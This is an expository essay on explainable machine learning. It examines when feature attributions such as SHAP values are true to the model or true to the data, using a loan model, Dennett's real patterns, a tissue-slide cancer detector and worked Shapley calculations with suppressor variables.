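# When explanations of machine-learning models must reflect real relationships and not only the model's predictions

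## What an explanation of a model can be about

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. A computer works out the rule from past examples instead of being given it by a programmer. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse, and scientists to predict things like crop yields. Many of these rules are too large for anyone to follow by reading them, so researchers have built many methods for explaining them. This field, called "explainable AI" (XAI) or "interpretable machine learning", grew quickly from about 2015.

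An explanation of a model may describe what the model does with its inputs. It may also describe the part of the world its training data came from, such as which factors tend to accompany loan default, illness or a good harvest. People often move from one kind of description to the other without noticing, which is risky.

### A small loan model

Suppose a lender keeps records of several thousand past borrowers. Each record holds three *features*, or input variables: yearly income, existing debt, and whether the borrower's postcode lies in the northern or the southern half of the city. It also holds the *target*, the outcome that the lender wants to predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted. Together the records form the *training data*. A fitting procedure searches for the rule that best matches features to target and arrives at this one, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

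risk score = 0.20 − 0.002 × income + 0.005 × debt + 0.06 (if the postcode is northern)

The risk score is the model's *prediction*, an estimate of the probability of default. In *Terminology*, a chapter of a standard textbook, Molnar calls a prediction the model's "guess" at the target. The prediction, which is only the output of a formula, is easily confused with the target, which is a fact about a borrower. This lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.25. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and lives in the north scores 0.20 − 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.28, so the lender refuses her.

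The *data-generating process* is whatever in the world produces the incomes, debts, addresses and defaults in the records. It includes wages, rents and layoffs, as well as the lender's earlier choices about whom to lend to and the way its clerks log a missed payment. The model has access to this process only through the records. Another chapter of Molnar's textbook, *Methods Overview*, describes a stack with the world at the bottom, then the data captured from it, then the model learned from the data, and at the top the explanation that people read.

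### Forms of explanation

The loan formula is a readable model. Anyone can see that each extra thousand dollars of debt adds 0.005 to the score, so the formula is its own explanation. Short decision trees and lists of if-then rules are also readable. Neural networks and random forests (which pool the outputs of many decision trees) are not, so if the lender switched to one of them, it would need a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after training.

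Feature attributions are the most common kind of explanation. They give each feature a score for its part in a prediction, or in the model as a whole. For the loan formula, these scores can be calculated by hand. Suppose the average applicant earns $50,000 and owes $10,000, and one applicant in four lives in the north. The average score is then 0.165, and the refused applicant's score of 0.28 is 0.115 higher. Her income accounts for 0.02 of the gap, her debt for 0.05 and her postcode for 0.045. *Methods Overview* points out that for a linear model like this one, these numbers are the Shapley values, a way of dividing credit borrowed from game theory. The popular method SHAP computes Shapley values for models too complex to work through by hand.

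A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the complicated one. The lender might train a small decision tree to reproduce a network's scores for all applicants and then read the tree. LIME, another widely used method, builds a surrogate that imitates the model only near the case to be explained. A *local* explanation like this covers one prediction, whereas a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over the whole range of inputs.

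Counterfactual explanations describe a change in the inputs that would have altered the decision. If the refused applicant had owed $14,000 instead of $20,000, her score would have been 0.25 and she would have got the loan. An income of $55,000 would have had the same effect.

Many post-hoc methods work without looking inside the model. *Methods Overview* reduces them to four steps: draw a sample of the data, alter it, collect the model's predictions for the altered records, and aggregate the results. Some methods also compare those predictions with recorded outcomes. In the others, the sample is the only source of information about the world, and the rest of the explanation comes from querying the model.

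### Four things to explain

None of these forms settles what an explanation is for. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, traced much of the disagreement over what makes an explanation good to a prior confusion about the *explanandum*, the thing to be explained. He listed four candidates and called the list incomplete:

1. *The output near one input.* Why do this applicant, and applicants very like her, score around 0.28? Local explanations answer this.
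2. *The model's whole input-output behaviour.* For the loan model the formula is a full answer.
3. *How a different input would change the output.* Counterfactual explanations answer this, and they leave the model's mechanism out of the account.
4. *How the model captures real patterns.* Hancox-Li takes "real pattern" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom it is, roughly, a regularity that allows a shorter description of the data than listing them item by item.

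The questions about outputs overlap, since anyone who has the formula can work out how the model treats applicants similar to any given one, and can find every counterfactual. Answering these questions takes only a copy of the model and some computing time, while answering the question about real patterns also takes evidence about borrowers. Hancox-Li observed that people often have the question about real patterns in mind when they judge explanations but seldom say so.

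A real pattern need not be causal. In Hancox-Li's example, two variables interact strongly in several models that all perform well. This may be a clue to how the variables are related in the world, even if neither affects the other. They may share a common cause, or stand in for other properties that are causally connected.

The field has no consistent terms for distinguishing explanations of a model from explanations of the relationships in the data. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) reserves "interpretability" for the structure of the model and "explainability" for its connection to scientific knowledge and data, but other papers use the two words interchangeably or define them differently. It is clearer to call an explanation *true to the model* if it correctly describes what the trained model does with its inputs, and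 *true to the data* if it correctly describes how features and target are related in the data-generating process.

### One sentence, two readings

Suppose the lender writes to the refused applicant, "Postcode raised your risk score." This is correct as a statement about the model's output for inputs close to hers, because with a southern postcode and no other changes, she would have scored 0.22 and received the loan.

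But she may well take the letter to mean that people in her part of the city default more often and that the model has learned this. That could be false. Imagine that northern employers pay $30,000 more than southern ones for the same work, that higher northern rents use up the whole difference, and that debts are the same in both halves of the city. Repayment depends on income after rent, which is also the same in both halves, so northern and southern borrowers default at the same rate. However, the model's data include only income before rent. To predict well, the model must discount northern incomes by $30,000, and at 0.002 per thousand dollars that comes to exactly the 0.06 in the formula. The postcode term corrects a misleading income figure. It does reflect a fact about the world, that among people with the same *recorded* income, northerners have less to spend, but that is not what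 the applicant would gather from the letter.

Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable when it has no association with the target on its own but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a similar case in which a loan model uses age to remove age-related effects from other features. An attribution method then marks age as important, though age does not predict default.

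An explanation can also misdescribe the model yet suggest a pattern that is real. Suppose a factory closure has pushed up defaults in the north, and the debts of northern borrowers already reflect it. A model could then predict default from debt alone and give postcode a weight of zero. "Postcode raised your risk score" would be false of that model, but the pattern the applicant infers from it, that northern borrowers default more often, would be real.

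Such divergences can occur even when models predict well. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports a test with credit features, such as payment history and recent inquiries, whose true importance was known. Several kinds of model reached low error, but SHAP gave the features different importances for different models and sometimes ranked them in a different order. These sets of importances cannot all be right about the process that produced the data, though each may fairly describe its own model.

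A real association between a feature and an outcome can still fail to be causal. *Goals of Interpretability*, also from Molnar's textbook, describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The hospital data did contain this association, because doctors treated asthma patients earlier and more aggressively. Concluding that asthma itself lowers the risk would mistake the association for a causal relation, in which changing the feature would change the outcome.

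### Explanations of models passed off as explanations of the world

Afroogh and colleagues, several dozen researchers from universities and technology companies, argue that this slippage is routine. They write that "by default, XAI explains the model, not the world". They sort claims by whether they concern the model or the world, and by whether the relation behind them is causal or merely correlational. The table lists their four types, with examples from the loan model added.

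| | Explanation of the model | Explanation of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal relation** | Correct account of what drives the output. *The northern postcode added 0.06 to the score.* | Correct about the model, wrongly extended to the world. *Living in the north makes people default.* |
| **Correlational relation** | Correlation inside the model, wrongly presented as causal. *Tenants score higher, so the model penalises renting* (renting is not among its inputs). | Correlation in the model, presented as the explanation of a real event. *Tenants score higher, so renting is why these borrowers defaulted.* |

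Three of the table's four cells describe mistakes, and none covers a correct claim about the world. The table is a catalogue of errors, so the lack of such a cell doesn't imply that explanations of models can never teach anyone about the world. Afroogh and colleagues accept that attributions can suggest hypotheses, and that stronger claims are justified once there is evidence of causal structure and the relation holds across different environments.

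An obvious reply is that these methods are meant only to describe models, so there is nothing to complain of if they do so faithfully. Afroogh and colleagues answer that the field does not act as if it were concerned only with models, since it seeks the trust of doctors and investors, offers its products for high-stakes decisions, and speaks of "reasons" and "decision factors". This is a fair point about how people present explanations, but it leaves open how people read them.

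The evidence that people mistake explanations of a model for facts about the world is suggestive but indirect. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants generally understood what an explanation contained. When they wanted something it did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it, and further explanations did not reliably correct them. In a follow-up with 316 people, a chatbot helped by stating what an explanation could not support and then supplying a more suitable one. The misreadings were largely about the model, though. For instance, some participants took a curve of how the score responds to one feature as a measure of that feature's importance. The study shows that people read too much into explanations, which makes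 it likely that they also draw unsupported conclusions about the world, but it did not measure whether they do.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give an invented example. A bank refuses a 32-year-old applicant and tells her that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to earn more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and her income has changed, but the explanation doesn't guarantee this. Experts can misread explanations too. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, list the belief that explanations reveal causal relations in the real world among the known errors of interpretation, and compare such errors with scientists' long history of misreading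 p-values.

Better models and better explanation methods would not remove the difficulty. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a model's predictions can be checked against outcomes, and an explanation against the model, but neither check tests how the phenomenon itself works. The loan model could pass both perfectly. Northern borrowers might miss instalments because rent uses up their high wages, or because those wages are paid too irregularly. Both situations might leave the same records, and studying the formula would not show which one was real.

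Evidence that would tell them apart, such as rent records, payslips, data from other cities or perhaps an experiment, takes time and money to gather, so demanding it of every explanation would be wasteful. A lender that only wants accurate scores may have no use for it, and Hancox-Li grants that people who care only about a model's current predictions need not mind whether its mathematics reflects anything real. But the refused applicant wants to know whether the lender had a good reason, and whether paying off $6,000 would make her a safer borrower or only improve her score. An economist may want to learn why people default, and the lender's own engineers have to decide what data to collect next. Which of these uses need an explanation that captures a real pattern, and which need only one that is true to the model?

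## What counts as a real pattern

Sorting those uses first requires knowing what makes a pattern real. Hancox-Li borrowed the term without developing it, adding only that he meant large-scale regularities, not microscopic ones. The term comes from *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991). Dennett wanted to know in what sense people's beliefs exist if brain science finds nothing in the head that matches them one by one, and he first worked out his answer on six pictures made of black and white dots.

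### Shorter than the list

Each picture, or "frame", has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black, and so on, which made five black bars. Random noise then spoiled some of the dots, a few in one frame and many in another. One can send an exact copy of a frame by listing its dots one at a time, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). For a frame with little noise, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it takes fewer bits. In the noisiest frame, so many dots break the rule that listing them takes as much space as listing all 900.

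Dennett calls a pattern in data real if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore be real before anybody notices it. In his example, the same program prints six frames of bars with varying amounts of noise. The bars are a real pattern in five of the frames but not in the noisiest.

The same test works for loans. Take 1,000 past loans, half of which ended in default, and suppose the receiver already knows each borrower's income, debt and postcode but not the outcomes. Listing the outcomes costs 1,000 bits. Now suppose that a rule computed from the features is right for 900 of the loans. The sender can state the rule and then say which 100 loans break it. If exceptions occur with probability p, an efficient code needs

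H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per loan to identify them. H(0.1) is 0.469, so the exceptions cost about 469 bits, and the pattern is real if stating the rule takes fewer than 531. A formula like the lender's fits easily. It has four coefficients and a cut-off, which at 20 bits per number come to 100 bits, plus a little for the layout.

A rule can be accurate without showing that the features are related to the target. If only 100 of the 1,000 borrowers had defaulted, the rule "everyone repays" would be right 90% of the time without using any feature. It would pass the test, but the only pattern it describes is that most borrowers repay. To show that the features are related to the target, a rule has to describe the outcomes in fewer than about 469 bits, the length of the shortest description that ignores the features.

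The length of the rule matters too, because a long enough rule could contain the answers. Dennett considers a version of this in which the sender names the frames A to F and transmits one letter. A general system would need a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so each name would be as long as the list it replaced.

One set of data can contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who use different rules to bet on what comes next. In the loan case, Jones's rule might take 50 bits to state and be right 90% of the time, for a total of 519 bits. Brown's might take 200 bits and be right 95% of the time, for a total of 486. Both make money, but they disagree about some borrowers and about which defaults are noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has the true pattern, and that the choice between their rules can depend on how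 much an error costs and how much calculation one can do. If he is right, two lenders could give the same applicant different reasons, each based on a real pattern.

### Three relationships under one word

Dennett's test applies to data already collected. People who ask whether a model has found something real usually want to know more, such as whether the relationship will hold next year, in another city, or after someone intervenes. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

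| Relationship | Loan example | Evidence needed | Uses that might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same-source association:** holds for new cases from the same source | Among this lender's next applicants, those with high debts will default more often | Records from the same source, kept out of training | Scoring applicants from the same population |
| **Stable association:** persists when the setting changes | High debts go with default in other cities and in a recession | Records from settings unlike the training data | Using the model elsewhere, forming scientific hypotheses, deciding what data to collect |
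| **Causal relation:** changing the feature would change the target | Paying off debt makes a borrower less likely to default | An experiment, or observational data plus defensible assumptions about what causes what | Advising an applicant on how to become a safer borrower |

It is less clear whether the reasons a lender must give a refused applicant have to be causal or whether a correlation is enough. The applicant might accept that people with debts like hers often default, or she might insist that the debts must cause the defaults.

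To show that an association holds in other data from the same source, the lender only has to set some records aside. To show that a relation is causal, the lender might have to pay off part of the debts of randomly chosen borrowers and see whether they default less than the rest. These relationships also don't form a strict hierarchy. A causal relation need not be stable, since paying off debt could prevent defaults in a city with steady jobs but do little where the main factory has closed. A relation can also be stable without being causal, as when a falling barometer precedes storms in many places even though changing its reading wouldn't cause one.

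Dennett wrote in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he describes has thereby discovered a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The example works because one can put the sign up, take it down and count the customers. A lender's records contain no such trial, and the pneumonia patients with asthma show what can go wrong without one. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, separate prediction from causation more carefully. They argue that a model can capture "modal structure", meaning facts about what would or must happen and not merely what did, without capturing causes. Persistent success in prediction is a sign of modal structure, and successful intervention is a sign of causal structure in particular.

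### A cancer detector in two hospitals

An experiment with tissue slides illustrates the difference between a same-source and a stable association. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained an image-recognition network to tell whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread. The slides came from two Dutch hospitals, Radboud University Medical Center (RUMC) and Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital (CWZ), which prepare and stain tissue differently. Each contributed ten slides on which pathologists had marked the tumours. The network started from random settings and trained only on RUMC slides, so everything it learned came from them. Pizzochero and Ratti trained it five times, keeping back two RUMC slides each time.

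They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen cancerous patch higher than a randomly chosen patch without cancer. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. The average AUC was 0.98 on the held-out RUMC slides and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from CWZ.

The 0.98 score establishes only a same-source association, since a network that relied on RUMC's way of preparing slides would score just as well on RUMC's slides. To interpret the 0.94 score, Pizzochero and Ratti divide the real patterns in each hospital's slides into those specific to that hospital and those shared by both. Because the network was not trained on the patterns specific to CWZ, its success there must rest at least partly on the shared patterns, which they take to be the ones that distinguish cancerous tissue.

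The numbers do not fully support that last step. The shared patterns include anything the two hospitals have in common, even an artefact of a preparation step that both use, and moving between two hospitals in one country is a modest change of setting. The training procedure also varied the colour and brightness of the patches at random, which makes a network less likely to rely on the stain. Without this precaution, the drop at CWZ might have been larger. Pizzochero and Ratti grant that one might be tempted to read the constancy across hospitals as causal, but they call that reading contentious and remain agnostic about realism.

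They also describe training as a search for real patterns, arguing that a trained model describes how inputs map to labels more briefly than a full list would. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because their network, a standard design called ResNet18, has about 11 million adjustable numbers, while the labels of its training patches, at most 32,000, would fit in 32,000 bits. But someone could send the labels without sending the network, if sender and receiver both run the same training procedure on the labels sent so far and use the resulting network to shorten the next batch. The message then gets shorter only if the network does well on patches it has not yet met, so this kind of compression amounts to predicting new cases from the same source.

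The main question of the paper is whether the outputs of such models deserve the name "prediction" at all. Philosophers of science say that a theory *accommodates* the evidence it was built to fit and *predicts* evidence it was not built to fit. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most successes of machine learning lie nearer to accommodation, because the new inputs contain patterns that already shaped the model in training. To place an output between the two extremes, they devised a score. The network converts each patch into 512 numbers before deciding, and patches that it treats alike get similar numbers. The score is

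S = (average distance from the new patch to its k nearest training patches) / √2

where √2 is the greatest distance possible. An S of 0 means that the patch coincides with training patches as the network encodes them, and an S of 1 means that it is as far from them as it could be. With k = 10, the median S of the correctly classified CWZ patches was 0.11, and none was above 0.36. For the misclassified patches the median was 0.19. Among correct answers, the network's confidence fell steeply as S rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 (at k = 100).

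Pizzochero and Ratti got similar results with ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter protein model from Meta. They took 300 proteins that entered a public database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended, and hid 15% of the amino acids in each. The model's correct guesses had a median S of 0.17 at k = 10.

These results support the claim that models perform best on familiar data. However, S is an incomplete measure of familiarity because it does not reflect staining differences that the network ignores. At k = 1,000, correctly classified patches had a median S of 0.18 at RUMC and 0.19 at CWZ. Pizzochero and Ratti take the similarity of these values as further evidence of accommodation. It may equally mean that the network had learned to ignore the stain, which would be desirable for anyone seeking a stable association.

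Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's Successes*, adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that the predictive success of an AI system such as GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations" inside it. A quasi-representation is like a representation in every way except that it need not be *about* anything. Realists and anti-realists can both accept the argument because it relies on this weaker notion.

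Pizzochero and Ratti regard quasi-representations as close to real patterns, but they think the argument fails. They say that success on new cases from the same source may come from quirks of the measuring apparatus, and that success in a changed setting is no miracle because training explains it. Their first point is convincing, but the second is weaker. Training on RUMC slides explains success at CWZ only if the network picked up something common to both sets of slides, which is roughly what the argument was meant to prove.

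### An artefact, a proxy and a planet

Suppose one laboratory sends suspicious samples to a technician who stains them darker, so that "dark means cancer" is right for 900 of 1,000 patches, half of them cancerous. The arithmetic is the same as for the loans, and the pattern is real on Dennett's definition. It also reflects a fact about the data-generating process, which includes the technician. At a second hospital without this habit, the rule is right only half the time. Pooling 1,000 patches from each hospital still does not reveal the artefact. The rule is right for 70% of the 2,000 patches, and listing its exceptions takes about 1,763 bits, which leaves more than 200 bits for stating a very short rule. Only checking each hospital separately shows that the association is not stable. Engineers call a model's reliance on such a feature shortcut learning.

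Postcode is a harder case because whether it is part of a real pattern depends on the other features. Where higher rents cancel out higher northern wages, postcode shortens the description only in combination with recorded income, so the real pattern involves both features. In the city with the factory closure, postcode is informative by itself because it stands in for lost jobs. That association may last for years, but a borrower who moved south would still be out of work, and a lender with employment records might not need the postcode.

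The third case is a regularity that isn't causal. Geocentric astronomers combined circular motions around the Earth to predict the positions of the planets to several significant figures, and Ladyman and Nefdt hold that even these models captured some modal structure. Kepler's model captured more of it. It places Venus and Mercury inside the Earth's orbit, so it implies that both show a full set of phases, as the Moon does. But Kepler described only the planets' motions, and Newton later identified the force behind them.

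A model's outputs can follow a real pattern even when the parts named in an explanation correspond to nothing real. For example, one could explain a geocentric model's prediction of a planet's position by showing how much each of the model's circles contributes to it. The explanation would be perfectly true to the model, and the predictions would be good, but the circles don't exist.

Some researchers conclude that because most machine-learning models are predictive and not causal, it is a mistake to hold their explanations to the standards of science. Hancox-Li replies that non-causal models can still be informative. Few real processes resemble a decision tree, but a tree may still suggest hypotheses that researchers can test by other means. Physicists similarly use "phenomenological" models to describe large-scale behaviour before anyone has a theory of its causes. Some explanations may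 not be causal at all, because they appeal to constraints on a system. Among the many kinds of explanation in science, Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* includes explaining a falling cat's movements by the conservation of angular momentum.

I think Hancox-Li's reply succeeds against the claim that only causal models can teach anything.

It does not show that any particular model is informative. The geocentric circles are a reason to test hypotheses drawn from a model before believing them.

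### Is reality too cheap?

If a technician's habit can produce a real pattern, it may be unclear which patterns are not real. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that if any pattern is real, all of them are. Any set of data is the sum of any chosen pattern and a remainder, and what one project treats as the remainder can contain the pattern another project discovers. In measurements of sea height, for example, oceanographers find a bulge at the equator due to the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and small local differences due to tides, winds and currents.

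McAllister rejects compression as a test of whether a pattern is real because the result depends on the noise. If the other influences on the data change while a cause and its pattern stay the same, a bogus pattern may compress the data better than the genuine one. He also rejects prediction as a test, because a pattern that "fails" in new data is still present there with more noise, and any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary.

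The objection that Dennett's definition counts too many patterns as real is partly unfair, since most arbitrary patterns save no space. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames but fewer than 2⁸⁹¹ descriptions of 890 bits or less, so no system of description can shorten more than about one frame in 500 by ten bits or more. Compression is rare in random data but common in records of the world, where many causes overlap, and the definition doesn't distinguish the resulting patterns that concern cancer from those that concern the laboratory. McAllister is also right that no level of noise separates patterns that exist from those that don't, but a doctor at CWZ still has good reason to care whether the AUC there is 0.94 or 0.5.

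Several philosophers have proposed stricter definitions. James Ladyman and Don Ross (2007) hold that a real pattern must support predictions about unobserved cases, and that no other real pattern may support the same predictions more economically. McAllister objects that this definition relies on current physics to determine which predictions are possible, and that it allows at most one real pattern in any set of data. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) moves the test from the data to the interpreter, so that a system truly has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation under which the pattern appears. This rules out far-fetched interpretations, but "dark means cancer" would presumably pass because a very short program can compute it.

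Ladyman's requirement of triangulation is more useful for judging models. It holds that a real thing can be detected by more than one kind of measurement. Atoms won general acceptance when different kinds of experiment yielded the same count of them, and tectonic plates did when magnetic data from the ocean floor supported the evidence from rocks and fossils. Dot pictures offer only one kind of data, which is why they make it look easy for a pattern to count as real. For the tissue slides, a second kind of measurement might be a laboratory test that marks tumour cells by their proteins. The test should mark the same patches as the network if the network has found cancer, but different ones if it has only picked up on how the slides were stained. Agreement among several networks trained on the same slides could not replace this test, because they could all have learned the same artefact.

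## Crediting the features a model uses or the features tied to the outcome

A real pattern can link several features, as it did with recorded income and postcode in the loan example, but a feature attribution has to give each feature a separate score. When features are correlated, it is defensible either to credit only the features in the model's formula or to spread the credit over all the features that carry the same information. The Shapley value, the basis of the SHAP method, can be calculated either way, and the two versions differ in a single step.

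### Dividing a prediction among features

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce Shapley values with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which set S of employees comes to work. To find one employee's share, take each group that lacks her, note how much the profit rises when she joins, and average the rises:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

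Here n is the number of employees, and the sum runs over every group S without employee i. The weights have a simple meaning. If the employees arrive one at a time, in every possible order, φᵢ is the average rise in profit when i arrives. Two employees can arrive in only two orders, so for them

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

In an explanation, features take the place of employees, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. But most models cannot run with an input missing. The loan formula needs an income, a debt and a postcode, so computing its output "without debt" requires filling in different debt values and averaging the results.

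The *interventional* value function fills the gaps from the whole data set, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The *observational* value function fills them only from cases that match the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

If high earners tend to owe more, the interventional version still pairs a high income with anybody's debts, while the observational version pairs it with debts typical of high earners. "Interventional" here means changing the model's inputs, not anything in the world. Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer the names "marginal" and "conditional", which avoid the ambiguity.

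A small example shows how much the choice matters. The model outputs its first feature, f = x₁, and ignores its second, x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1.

| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

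The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. There, the interventional calculation keeps x₁ at its average of 0, while the observational one uses the expected value of x₁ given x₂, which is 0.8 because the features are correlated. The interventional credits are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The observational credits are ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 for x₁ and ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4 for x₂, so x₂ gets 40% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

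Each approach has a technical drawback. Interventional values can require the model's output for combinations of features that never occur, such as a tall adult who weighs as much as a toddler, and the model's behaviour there may be arbitrary. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) accepts this as necessary for insight into the model's mechanism. Observational values are hard to estimate because few cases match exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the extreme case, in which no other record shares any of the applicant's values. Any one feature is then enough to identify her, so the first feature added receives all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Practical methods therefore have to estimate how the features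 vary together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does so with large models pretrained on tables of data.

A chart labeled SHAP may show either the marginal or the conditional version. SHAP's inventors defined it in 2017 with the conditional expectation, but the estimation method they proposed computes the marginal one, as *shapr* (2025) points out. The confusion continues in later papers. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal version dominates recent work and the common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard.

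### Mortality, loans and genes

The labels "true to the model" and "true to the data" come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that the right value function depends on the application, supporting this with three examples, all using linear models. They were replying to earlier papers that had argued that one value function was right in general. For example, Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020) held in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that only unconditional (interventional) expectations express what it means to drop a feature.

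The f = x₁ effect appeared in real health data. Researchers used records of 25,535 people from a US health survey to train a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional values gave BMI no credit. Observational values gave it a substantial share, because it is correlated with features the model uses, and reduced the shares of the other features.

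"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, as a case where explanations should reflect what the model uses. The researchers trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. They then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to their averages one at a time, and tracked the predicted risk. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

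This result was almost certain in advance. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. That is exactly how much the output falls when the feature goes to its average and nothing else changes. The test shows that interventional values describe the formula correctly, which is what an applicant needs if she wants to know how the bank's model scored her. It says nothing about whether anyone became more likely to repay.

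The third example concerned drug research, where scientists care about biology and not about any one model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At each position in the list, the observational ranking had recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

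This is because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the gene it keeps may be the wrong one. Observational values give some of the credit to the dropped genes. Interventional values also recovered more of the true genes when the Lasso was replaced with an Elastic Net, which has a second penalty that favours sharing weight among correlated features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues judged the two approaches similarly effective. The observational calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

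So an analyst can get closer to the data by choosing a different model and then explaining it faithfully. The gene test also favoured the observational approach in a way that real problems may not. The response depended only on 40 genes, so the best predictor would have used only those genes. The main danger was that the model would miss a true cause, and spreading the credit reduces that danger. Spreading the credit does not help when a good model needs a feature that has no tie to the outcome.

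### Observational credit for a suppressor

Such features are called suppressor variables. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker for it whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that the model uses sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. Postcode was a suppressor variable in the loan model, where it corrected a misleading income figure.

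The simplest version comes from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Let the target Y and a nuisance X₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the measured feature be

X₁ = Y − X₂

The model f = X₁ + X₂ then predicts Y perfectly. When Y = 1 and X₂ = 2, X₁ is −1, and the linear formula gives interventional credits of −1 to X₁ and 2 to X₂.

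The observational credits need two conditional averages. Half the variance of X₁ comes from Y, so on learning that X₁ = −1 one expects an output of −0.5. Learning that X₂ = 2 says nothing about Y, so the expected output stays at 0. The credits are

φ₁ = ½(−0.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.25

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − (−0.5)) = 0.75

The observational method gives three quarters of the credit to X₂, a feature that is independent of the target. It therefore fails to be true to the data, even though it uses the data's correlations and the model predicts the target without error. The method correctly gives X₂ no credit by itself. All of X₂'s credit comes from the ordering in which X₁ is added first, because X₂ then indicates how far X₁ is from the target.

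Causal diagrams explain why. X₁ is a *collider*, a common effect of Y and X₂. Two independent causes become associated among cases that share the same effect: if X₁ is fixed at −1, a larger X₂ must go with a larger Y. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example in which a patient eats breakfast before a test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the reading is 130. From these numbers, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if the breakfast was small (C = 20) but well under 1% if it was large (C = 100), because the food then accounts for the reading. Observational Shapley values accordingly count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. A reader could take this to mean that a big breakfast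 protects people from the disease.

### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues proposed a minimum standard that would rule out such results, which Haufe and colleagues call the *statistical association property* (SAP). An attribution method has it if any significant credit eⱼ to a feature implies that the feature and the target are statistically dependent:

eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

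The property depends only on the data, so researchers can test it on artificial data where they have chosen which features carry information. It is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, since a stain that happens to accompany cancer in one hospital's slides would satisfy it.

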